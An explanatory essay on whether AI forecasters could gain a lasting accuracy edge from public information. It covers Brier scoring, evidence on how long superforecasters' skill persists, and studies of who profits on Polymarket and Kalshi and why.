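# Would AI forecasters with a lasting edge on public information shift power and trust?

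## What an edge on public information is and how it is measured

Judgemental forecasting means putting a probability on a future event whose outcome anyone can check later, such as an election, a ceasefire or a central bank's next rate decision. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. An AI forecaster is a language model that does the same task, usually with web search and several separate runs whose results are combined into one probability.

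Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes what it is like to use an AI forecaster. Alexander asked a system built by the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A system from another startup, Preseen, gave 8.8%. Alexander also asked a human superforecaster, someone selected for top accuracy in a large tournament called the Good Judgment Project or by the company that grew out of it. She said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The closeness of the answers is reassuring, but they could all be wrong, and nobody can score them before 2040.

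The question is whether an AI forecaster can be more accurate than its rivals using only public information, whether that edge would last, and how much power and trust it should bring. This matters to an investor considering a fund that trades on the forecasts, a ministry that might plan around them, a regulator who suspects that a few operators are profiting at everyone else's expense, and a voter who reads that a candidate has an 11% chance of winning. They all first need a way to measure the accuracy of forecasts that are given as probabilities.

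### Scoring a probability

Nobody can mark a single probability right or wrong unless it was 0 or 100%. If a forecaster says 70% and the event doesn't happen, she may still have had the odds right. A long run of forecasts is easier to check. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts that failed this test. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

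Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. For a yes/no event, a sharper forecast is one closer to 0 or 100%.

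The Brier score combines the two. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", which doubles the score and gives a range of 0 to 2. *Calibration in Context* (2026) still uses that form, so scores from different papers may be on different scales. The same paper splits the average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate events with different chances), plus uncertainty (the score of someone who knew only the overall rate).

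The reason for squaring becomes clear when a forecaster is tempted to shade her answer. Suppose the true chance is p and she says q. With probability p the event happens and she scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and she scores q². Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her forecast doesn't affect the first term. The second term, which *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) also gives as (q − p)², is the part she can avoid, and it is zero only when q equals p. So she gets her best expected score by stating exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

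Some natural-looking scoring rules don't reward honest forecasts. If the score is the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects an error of 0.42 by reporting 70% but only 0.30 by reporting 100%, so exaggerating improves the expected score. Under the Brier score, which squares the distance, the expected error is 0.21 for the honest forecast and 0.30 for the exaggerated one. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

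### The market price as a forecast

Many events already have a public forecast to beat. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a price of X cents implies a probability of X%, because anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy and anyone who thinks it's lower has a reason to sell.

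Economists have argued about how literally to read a market price as a probability. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that if traders don't mind risk and each stakes a whole budget, a price of 0.75 reveals only that 75% of them think the chance is above 0.75. Their average belief could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.94. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is the extreme case. If traders are cautious in one standard way (logarithmic utility) and their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, the price equals their average belief. Under other plausible assumptions, the price is usually within about a percentage point of the average belief when beliefs aren't too spread out, and the gaps are largest at prices near $0 and $1.

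The dispute matters less than it seems to for measuring an edge, because anyone can score a price against outcomes like any other forecast, whether or not it reflects traders' opinions. If prices near the extremes did turn out to be predictably wrong, anyone could look up that pattern and use it.

### Why a valuable edge looks tiny

An edge is a forecaster's expected gain in accuracy over a named rival on the same questions. Suppose the public evidence on an event, used perfectly, supports a probability of 0.70, the market price is 0.60, and an AI forecaster gives 0.68.

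| | Error nobody can remove | Avoidable error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price, 0.60 | 0.2100 | 0.0100 | 0.2200 |
| AI forecast, 0.68 | 0.2100 | 0.0004 | 0.2104 |

The AI forecaster's edge is 0.0096, which is 96% of the possible gain over the price, and a leaderboard would show it as 0.21 against 0.22. On this one question, the forecaster does better than the price by 0.058 if the event happens and worse by 0.102 if it doesn't, so luck on a few dozen questions could easily hide the difference or reverse it. The edge looks larger to a trader, who pays 60 cents for a contract worth 70, an expected profit of a sixth of the stake before fees.

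Real gaps are about this small. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compared 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models with prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets. Among the best performers, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the price by 0.0076, Claude Fable 5 by 0.0039 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.0033. Simulated bets, sized by the difference between each forecast and the price, returned 39%, 29% and 27% respectively. The simulation overstates the returns because it assumed that the bets didn't move prices. One of the paper's authors works at Kalshi.

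A trading record alone can't establish that a forecaster is more accurate than the market. In the same data, one version of GPT-5.5 scored slightly worse than the price, by 0.0059, but its simulated bets still made 17%. Gu and colleagues explain how this can happen. If the price is 0.50, the true chance is 0.60 and the forecast is 0.90, the forecast is much further from the truth than the price is. Buying on that forecast still makes money on average, because the true chance is also above the price.

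A good score alone can't show an edge either. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models, without search, on a sample of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, but a constant forecast at the overall rate of "yes" would have scored 0.216, which is much closer to the models' scores. Scores also depend on the choice of questions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics (only 34 questions) and 0.205 on sports. Li and colleagues therefore compare two models by the difference in their scores on the questions both answered.

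Measuring an edge also requires comparing the forecaster with the right rival. In autumn 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 led all the models on market questions in ForecastBench, their forecasting benchmark. The prompts included the market's forecast, and the model had mostly copied it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the figures supplied, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. GPT-4.5 therefore had close to no edge over the market, even though it led the other models.

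### How anyone can have an edge on what everyone can see

Public information means anything a diligent outsider could lawfully find or buy. This includes a paid weather feed but excludes classified cables and a company's unannounced results. A forecaster can have an edge on public information by using it better than others who have the same access.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, explain the difference with coins. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should say 25%, for an expected Brier score of 0.1875. One who has seen the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, which lowers the expected score to 0.125. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin favours heads will give too high a probability in either position. Another forecaster sees the first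 toss and an unrelated coin that she mistakes for the second toss. She says 100% when both show heads and 0% otherwise, and she is wrong a quarter of the time, for an expected score of 0.25. Although she had real information, she would have scored better by ignoring both coins and saying 25%.

One way to get an edge is to find more of the relevant material, which makes a system that reads 212 sources in five minutes attractive. Another is to weigh the material better, without a consistent bias towards dramatic outcomes or the status quo.

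Making fewer random errors may matter most to a forecaster's edge. Satopää and colleagues studied three things that raised accuracy in the Good Judgment Project (training, teamwork, and grouping the top 2% of forecasters together) and found that all three worked mainly by reducing these errors, or noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and draw out information. If that carries over to AI forecasters, averaging many runs should help more against a lone analyst than against a busy market, where the price already pools many people's views.

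The last way to have an edge is to react sooner. If news breaks at noon and the price adjusts at 12:10, a forecaster who reacts at once has an edge for ten minutes. That edge can be worth money, but anyone measuring it has to compare the forecast with the price at the same moment. If they used the previous day's price, they would credit the forecaster with skill just for having seen later news.

The "true chance" in the formula depends on what information the forecaster has, as the coins also show. Forecasters limited to public information can't eliminate the 0.21 in the worked example. Someone who had seen both tosses would score 0, and insiders are sometimes in that position. Their edge lasts only until the information becomes public, and trading on it may be illegal.

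People disagree about how much avoidable error the best human forecasters still make. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because human performance is already close to the limit. In the formula, that would make (q − p)² nearly zero for the best human teams. Nobody observes p, so no single score can show whether they're right. Even if they are, AI could still forecast much better than a thinly traded market or an ordinary office.

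### Beating people and beating other machines

People often confuse two claims: that AI systems forecast better than humans, and that one operator's AI forecasts better than everyone else's. The operator has an advantage over rivals who also have AI only if the second is true.

People and machines currently forecast about equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points a question ahead of the ten best bots, a gap well within chance. But suppose machines pull clearly ahead, and a competitor in the worked example has its own, slightly worse AI forecaster, which gives a probability of 0.67. The competitor's expected score is 0.2109. The first operator's edge was 0.0096 over the old market price, but it is only 0.0005 over this competitor. If the competitor trades until the price reaches 0.67, the first operator's edge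 over the market also falls to 0.0005.

There are signs that this is already happening. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. In the earlier essay he judged the startups' "moats" to be "pretty small". He also spoke to a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat it, because the easy money had gone and people with similar systems had started competing for the rest.

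The investor needs the edge over other machines, because that's what a fund would be selling. The ministry may only need a system that forecasts better than its own analysts. Such a system is useful even if every other government has it, at least where the ministry isn't trying to outguess those governments.

That suggests an order for judging any such system. The first question is whether it has an edge, and over whom. The second is whether the edge would last, since a lead of six months and a lead of ten years have very different consequences. Who gains, and how much, is worth asking only after those two. How far to believe the forecasts is a separate decision, because a system can deserve trust without giving its owner any advantage. The last question is how to check the system, which is hardest for forecasts like the one about 2040, because they can't be scored in time to help anybody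 decide.

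## How long forecasting skill lasts in people

AI forecasters haven't been good for long enough to show whether a forecasting edge lasts for years. The best of the longer record on people comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2011 to 2015. It was one of five university-based groups in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other groups after two years.

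### The tournament and the top 2%

The project's leaders, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the first two years. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests before forecasting. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012. Volunteers picked which questions to answer and could revise their answers at any time. They earned $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. Their average Brier score was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

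To measure the benefits of training and teamwork, the project randomly gave some volunteers about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, and it put some in teams of about 15 while others worked alone. At the end of each year it named the top 2% from each condition superforecasters and put them in elite teams. There were five such teams in the second year. The organisers chose the 2% cut-off, so it doesn't mean that only 2% of people have any skill.

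*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the elite crowds of superforecasters in the fourth year with ordinary crowds more than three times as large. The superforecasters' combined forecasts were 21% more accurate, and the advantage was about the same whether people stated probabilities or traded in a play-money market. A plain average of the superforecasters' probabilities was still 15% more accurate than the project's most sophisticated combination of the ordinary forecasters' probabilities.

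### Why it wasn't just luck

A forecaster's score for a year is partly skill and partly luck. Top scorers probably had both, and the luck won't repeat, so they tend to fall back towards the average the next year. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If forecasting were all luck, top scorers would on average fall all the way back. Scores in one year would have no correlation with scores in the next, and only about 2% of the superforecasters would make the top 2% again.

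The correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65, and roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* traces both figures to *Superforecasting*, the book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. A correlation of 0.65 means that someone two standard deviations better than average in one year can expect to be 1.3 better in the next, and luck alone can't explain keeping about two-thirds of the lead.

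The 70% figure is harder to interpret. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% should finish in the top 2% again. To reach 70%, the superforecasters would have had to improve by about 0.9 standard deviations after selection. The figure may also include people who didn't finish in the top 2% again, because Atanasov and colleagues say superforecasters kept their status automatically unless they dropped out or asked to leave. The correlation is therefore better evidence of skill.

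Superforecasters probably improved somewhat after they were selected, because they got a title, stronger teammates and invitations to workshops with travel paid. Members of elite teams were also more likely than others to share news and ask each other questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they defied regression to the mean two years in a row. It credits motivation and "enriched environments" as well as ability, and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Nobody can say how large each part is, because the project didn't randomly assign some top scorers to stay in ordinary teams.

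Mellers and colleagues found that differences in forecasting skill lasted even among people outside the elite teams. Their main analysis excluded those teams and followed 743 other volunteers for two years. They picked the best 100 and the worst 100 after 25 questions had closed, when the volunteers had tried an average of only 15. On questions that closed later, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy. Some of that gap probably came from training and teamwork, since many volunteers stayed in the same training and team conditions in the second year. But being in a team had a correlation of only 0.30 with accuracy, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation.

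Skill persisted less in a later tournament. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) split one season of IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition into two halves of 94 questions each. For 326 forecasters, the correlation between the halves was 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the scoring method. Good Judgment's first two years had 85 and 114 questions, so the number of questions doesn't explain the difference. At a correlation of 0.40, a forecaster who was two standard deviations above average in one half would be expected to be only 0.8 above average in the other. Atanasov and colleagues found that market profits are an even less reliable guide to skill. This is probably because one large bet can decide a trader's whole season.

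### What superforecasters do better

With coin tosses, everyone knows the true odds. For real events nobody does, so Satopää and colleagues estimate bias, information and noise from many forecasts and outcomes. Their model works like this:

1. Each event has a hidden total, Z*, of all the signals for and against it, including signals that nobody can see yet. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Across events, Z* follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred so that the right share of events happen.
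2. A forecaster has her own reading of the signals, Z. Her bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*. Her information is the covariance of Z with Z*, which runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Her noise is the rest of the variance of Z, which has nothing to do with the outcome.
3. She doesn't know about her own bias or noise, so she turns her reading into a probability as if she had neither. The formula is Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the function that converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability.
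4. The researchers then look for the values of bias, information and noise that best fit a whole group's forecasts.

They applied this to yes/no questions that were open for at most 180 days, using each person's forecast from 30 days before the answer was known. "Yes" always meant a change from the status quo, so a positive bias means expecting too much change. The estimates below come from 140 questions and use Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

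| Group | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Trained teams | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The superforecasters were better on all three measures. To estimate how much each measure contributed to their advantage, Satopää and colleagues change an ordinary group's values to the superforecasters' values one at a time and record how far the expected Brier score falls at each step. The size of each fall depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a group knows nothing and is so noisy that it says 0 or 100% at random, for a score of 0.5. Giving it perfect information first doesn't help, because its forecasts are still random, so removing the noise afterwards gets credit for the whole 0.5. If the noise is removed first, the group says 50% every time and scores 0.25,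 and information gets credit for the other 0.25. The researchers average over every possible order, which in this case credits noise with 0.375 and information with 0.125.

By this method, lower noise explains about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals, lower bias 32% and better information 17%. The shares are almost the same for their advantage over trained teams, at 51%, 30% and 19%.

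The noise result is the most certain of the three. In every comparison, the model gives a probability of almost 100% that the better group had less noise, but only a 73% probability that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams. The shares are of the improvement the model predicts, which is smaller than the actual improvement. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, not just careless inconsistency.

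A large noise share is encouraging for AI forecasters, because running a model again takes little compute and averaging the runs reduces noise. Suppose one run is as noisy as an untrained volunteer, at 1.02. If errors are independent across runs, averaging the readings from four runs cuts the noise to 0.26, slightly below the superforecasters' level. But runs of the same model share their training and often find the same articles, so they will repeat some mistakes. If half the noise is common to every run, no number of runs can bring it below 0.51. These numbers are only illustrative, since Satopää and colleagues studied people.

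About ten days before questions closed, the superforecasters became more biased than the ordinary trained teams, apparently because they went to 0% while the event could still happen. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to win. Someone who believes an event is 5% likely gets a slightly better score 95% of the time by saying 0.5%. Her expected score is worse, but her chance of finishing first may be higher. The Brier score rewards honesty only if forecasters care about their average score, and a leaderboard can make them care about their rank instead.

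### Did they beat analysts with classified information?

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), on his blog Slate Star Codex, states the most famous claim about superforecasters, that they are "30% better than professional CIA analysts working off classified information". If true, this would mean that skill with public information can outweigh access to secrets.

The figure became public when someone leaked it to the columnist David Ignatius. The intelligence agencies never denied it, but much of the information behind it is classified, so outsiders can't fully check it. AI Impacts, citing a seminar, gives the gap as 25 to 30%. It says the comparison was between the Good Judgment Project's combined forecast and the price in a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts with access to classified information traded. To make its combined forecast, the project gave more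 weight to people with better records and then pushed the result closer to 0 or 100%.

The 30% figure compares one crowd's combined forecast with another crowd's market price. It doesn't mean that a typical superforecaster beat a typical CIA analyst by 30%. Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Goldstein and others as finding that superforecasters in teams were more accurate than analysts with classified access, but that finding doesn't show how much of the gap came from the people themselves.

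Some of the 25 to 30% gap may have come from the method of combining forecasts. In the project's fourth year, combined probabilities scored 6% better than a market among ordinary forecasters and 10% better among superforecasters, though the difference between the methods could have been due to chance. A difference of that size wouldn't explain the whole gap. However, the analysts' market may have worked less well than the project's, because only people with the right clearance could trade in it, and markets with few traders tend to be less accurate.

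The analysts may also have been working outside their fields. Analysts usually specialise, but the tournament's questions ranged from bond yields to Ebola, so an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the rouble. Some may have treated the market as a break from their real work. The result is therefore weak evidence of how superforecasters would do against a specialist on her own subject.

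A well-organised crowd of outsiders with public information probably did forecast better than the analysts' internal market, even though the analysts had access to secret information. This gives a ministry reason to look at how it combines its analysts' judgements before concluding that they need better sources or a better machine.

### Picking good forecasters early

The obvious way to find good forecasters is to give people a hundred questions and score their answers once the outcomes are known, but this is slow. Intelligence tests are quicker but predict accuracy only weakly. Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between a combined measure of intelligence and accuracy, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The correlation was the same for political knowledge and lower, at 0.10, for a test of open-minded thinking. The forecasters were mostly well-educated volunteers,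 so intelligence might matter more in a broader group. It also seemed to matter less with practice. One reasoning test's correlation with accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) found that how often people updated their forecasts was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. This doesn't prove that updating makes people accurate, because people who update often may simply care more and read more.

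Himmelstein and colleagues tested how quickly a track record becomes more useful than these other signs. Past performance, which included accuracy and activity, became a better predictor than the psychological tests after only about 20 questions had resolved. At first, the most useful part of it was the number of forecasts people had made, which partly reflects how often they updated. Past accuracy became the best predictor after about 40 questions.

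The scoring method made a large difference to how well past accuracy predicted later accuracy. The most successful method, borrowed from educational testing, allows for how hard each question was, how well it separated good forecasters from bad ones, and how close it was to being resolved. After 80 questions, a model using these scores along with tests and activity explained 57% of the variation in people's later accuracy, compared with 34% using simple scores. In a separate check on new questions, predictions from past performance had a correlation of 0.41 with later skill, against 0.22 for predictions from tests alone. Adding the tests to past performance didn't raise the correlation.

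Identifying good forecasters can start even before any question has resolved. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 measures of skill. One, the proxy score, is the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's combined forecast. It works because the crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members, so people who stay close to it are usually good forecasters.

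A proxy score is a poor way to find someone with an edge over the crowd, though. In the earlier worked example, the price was 0.60 and the public evidence supported 0.70. If the crowd's forecast was also 0.60, a forecaster who copied it would get a perfect proxy score, and one who worked out that the probability was closer to 0.68 would lose points. Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe contribution scores, which measure how much the crowd's accuracy changes when one person is left out. If 19 of 20 equally skilled people give the same forecast, the one who differs may be the only one adding anything new. An investor would care more about a forecaster's contribution, but it can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

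### How far ahead the record reaches

Almost all of this evidence concerns the near future. Across the four years of the Good Judgment Project, the median question was open for 82 days, and the longest in the first two years was open for 418 days. Within that range, AI Impacts reports, citing Tetlock and Gardner's book, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead.

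People's forecasting record is much weaker over longer periods. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, and he sees no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. The human superforecaster who gave a 5 to 10% chance that respiratory infections would halve by 2040 was therefore answering a very different kind of question from those that earned her the title.

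## How few traders profit in prediction markets, and why

The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers the same regardless of accuracy. People on prediction markets stake their own money, so the gains and losses of many traders might help show who can forecast. Polymarket is the easiest market to study because it records every trade on a public blockchain. The record identifies accounts but not their owners, and one person can have several accounts.

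About 69% of accounts have lost money since 2022, according to Charles Martineau, a finance researcher at the University of Toronto, cited by Silverman, Popper and Patino in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*. The amounts are usually small. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. The typical account lost less than $2, while 7% made more than $1,000 and 9% lost more than $1,000.

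Some traders would win a lot even if everyone were guessing, so researchers have to separate the skilled winners from the lucky ones to learn anything about foresight.

### Separating skill from luck

Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung tried to do this in *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, an April 2026 working paper. The Jerusalem Post reports that they studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which traded about $13.76 billion on 98,906 events from 2023 to 2025. They randomly flipped the directions of each account's trades, so that a purchase might become a sale, and repeated this 10,000 times to see what the account could have earned by luck. They classed an account as skilled if its real profit was higher than nearly all the random ones.

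Suppose one trader makes a dozen small bets and one of $1 million, all at a price of 50 cents, and wins the big one. About half of the random versions would also win it, so her $1 million profit is almost no evidence of skill. Another trader makes 400 bets of $1 at the same price and wins 220 of them. She earns only $40, but fewer than 3% of the random versions would do as well.

The test classed 3.14% of accounts, or about 54,000, as skilled. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) also quotes the 3.14% figure. But any test of this kind lets some lucky traders through. If 2.5% of random traders passed, for example, 1.72 million of them would produce 43,000 "skilled" accounts.

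The better evidence is that 44% of the skilled accounts passed the test again on trades outside the sample used to pick them. If they had only been lucky, they would have passed about as rarely as random traders do. Even so, more than half failed the second time. The comparable pass rate for mutual funds is about 10%. Some of that difference may arise because many Polymarket contracts settle within days, so an active trader builds up a long record quickly, while a fund manager may need years.

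Only 12% of the accounts that made the most money counted as skilled. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that skilled accounts and market makers (the 0.1% of accounts that post standing offers for others to accept) together took a little over 30% of the profits. Most of the rest must have gone to winners whose results could have been luck. Some of them may be good forecasters who haven't traded enough to show it, since the test included accounts with as few as ten trades.

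"Skilled" here means only that an account tended to pick the profitable side at the price it paid, whether through careful analysis, a fast news feed or inside information. But the skilled accounts seem to make prices more accurate. Lead researcher Gomez-Cram says in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes, and that they react to news as it arrives. The majority of accounts do most of the trading without making prices more accurate, and their losses fund the minority's gains. An AI forecaster trying to beat the price is therefore competing with a small group of good traders, and it gains little from being better than the average trader.

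### Why the biggest winners may not be the best forecasters

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) looked at 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Among users who made a profit, the top 1% took 76.5% of the gains. Differences in wealth alone could produce a figure like that, so it doesn't show that foresight is just as concentrated. If 100 equally good traders all earned 2% on their stakes, and 99 of them staked $1,000 each while the last staked $1 million, the last one would take 91% of the profit.

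If the top earners are much better forecasters than everyone else, they should keep winning. Akey and colleagues found that performance carried over only modestly from one month to the next, and they note that even this modest persistence may reflect which accounts stay in the sample rather than skill.

Traders' results can seem to persist from month to month if we look only at those who survive. Suppose some traders bet everything they have on a coin toss each month, while others make tiny bets. The reckless traders who are still there after two months must have won twice, and the cautious ones will have gained or lost almost nothing in either month. Among these survivors, those who won in the first month will tend to have won in the second, although nobody had any skill.

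These results are compatible with the 44% persistence that Gómez-Cram and his co-authors found. They tested whether an account beats random versions of itself, while monthly profit can depend on one large bet. The same problem made profits a poor guide to skill in the Good Judgment Project's play-money markets. So Polymarket probably has a small group of traders with lasting skill, but a list of top earners is a bad way to find them.

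Other ways of ranking traders can mislead too. InGame, a gambling news site, reports that contracts bought by the top 2% of traders paid out an average of 8 to 15 cents more than they cost, while those bought by the worst traders paid out about 15 cents less. It concludes that the winners aren't just lucky. But if the traders were ranked on the same trades, the top group's contracts had to pay out more than they cost, because that is what put those traders at the top. Ranking people by how well they guessed coin tosses would produce a similar gap. To show skill, someone would have to pick the traders first and then score their later bets.

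### Being right and getting a good price

Even traders who reliably make money may not be good forecasters. Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego divides trading skill into picking the right side and getting a good price. His working paper, summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, covers 222 million trades. Automated traders earned $133 million despite picking the winning side only 49.9% of the time, while ordinary traders picked it 51.3% of the time and lost money. Among human traders, the two skills were almost unrelated, with one explaining less than 1% of the variation in the other.

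Della Vedova counts an account as automated if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it is active, or makes 1,000 trades in total. This definition will include some very active human traders. Most of the automated accounts lost money too. In a similar analysis of trading since the start of 2025, Silverman and colleagues found that 823 users made most of the automated accounts' $131 million net profit.

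A trader can profit with no forecasting edge while an accurate forecaster loses. Suppose an event has a 64% chance of happening and "yes" contracts trade at about 60 cents. A market maker assumes the price is right and offers to buy "yes" at 58 cents and "no" at 38 cents. Two impatient traders accept. A forecaster correctly works out that the chance is 64% and orders "yes" immediately at whatever price is available. By the time her order goes through, others have reacted to the same news and the price is 66 cents. The forecaster also pays a fee of 7% of P(1 − P), where P is the price. Kalshi used this formula for people accepting offers until April 2025.

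| | Market maker | Accurate forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability (true chance 64%) | 60% | 64% |
| What she buys | One "yes" and one "no" | One "yes" |
| Total cost | 96 cents | 67.6 cents, including the fee |
| Expected payout | 100 cents | 64 cents |
| Expected profit | 4 cents | −3.6 cents |

The market maker gets her 4 cents whatever happens, because one of her two contracts must pay $1. The forecaster has the better Brier score but loses about 5% of her money on average. She could have avoided the loss with a limit order, which sets the highest price she is willing to pay, but then she might not have got the contract. In real trading, Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to use limit orders, while unsuccessful ones tend to accept the prices on offer. According to a May 2026 essay summarising *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, about one in five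 losing traders would have made a profit without the cost of accepting those prices.

Some traders can profit without predicting the outcome. If "yes" and "no" are briefly on sale for a combined 97 cents, anyone who buys both makes 3 cents. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* cites an estimate by four researchers at the IMDEA Networks Institute that traders made about $40 million from pricing inconsistencies on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to 'bot-like' bettors* reports that the biggest accounts involved appeared to be bots.

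Della Vedova's result is weaker evidence against foresight than it first appears, though. A trader who is right only half the time may still forecast well. Someone who pays 20 cents for events that happen 30% of the time is wrong in 70% of cases but makes a 50% return. Della Vedova allows for this by comparing each group's accuracy with the accuracy that prices implied, and no group did better than that. But about 70% of the automated traders' advantage came from timing. They bought more than eight days before a contract settled, on average, compared with about three days for casual traders. A trader who buys at 50 cents a contract that later costs 85 could simply be patient, but could also have seen sooner than others what the evidence implied. If so, some of what the paper calls execution is forecasting.

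Concentrated profit shows that a few traders have an advantage, but it may be more money, faster execution or lower trading costs rather than skill at forecasting. To judge whether a fund can forecast, an investor should ask for the probabilities it gave before each trade and compare them with the market price at the same moment.

### Makers, takers and longshots on Kalshi

Kalshi doesn't publish the results of individual accounts, but its data show which side of each trade posted the offer (the maker) and which accepted it (the taker). *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) used more than 300,000 contract prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found an average return of −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers.

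Both sides lost on average, even though one trader's loss is another's gain before fees, because these averages give every contract the same weight, whatever its price. Suppose a 5-cent "yes" contract wins only 3% of the time. Its buyer loses 40% on average. The buyer of the matching "no" contract pays 95 cents, wins 97% of the time and gains about 2% on average. The average of the two returns is −19%, although the buyers together paid $1 and got $1 back.

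The example also shows the favourite–longshot bias, the tendency for unlikely outcomes to cost too much and likely ones too little. On Kalshi, people lost over 60% of the money they put into contracts costing 10 cents or less. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned an average of 2.6%. A forecaster can gain an edge over the price by correcting for this bias, without any insight into the events themselves. Bürgi and colleagues also found some evidence that the bias was shrinking.

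On Polymarket, the average return on longshots depends on how contracts are weighted. Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while those at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. When he weighted every contract equally, the loss on longshots fell to 6.3 cents, and when he first grouped related contracts by event, it became a gain of 4.1 cents. Traders who bet against longshots there might therefore profit less than they expect.

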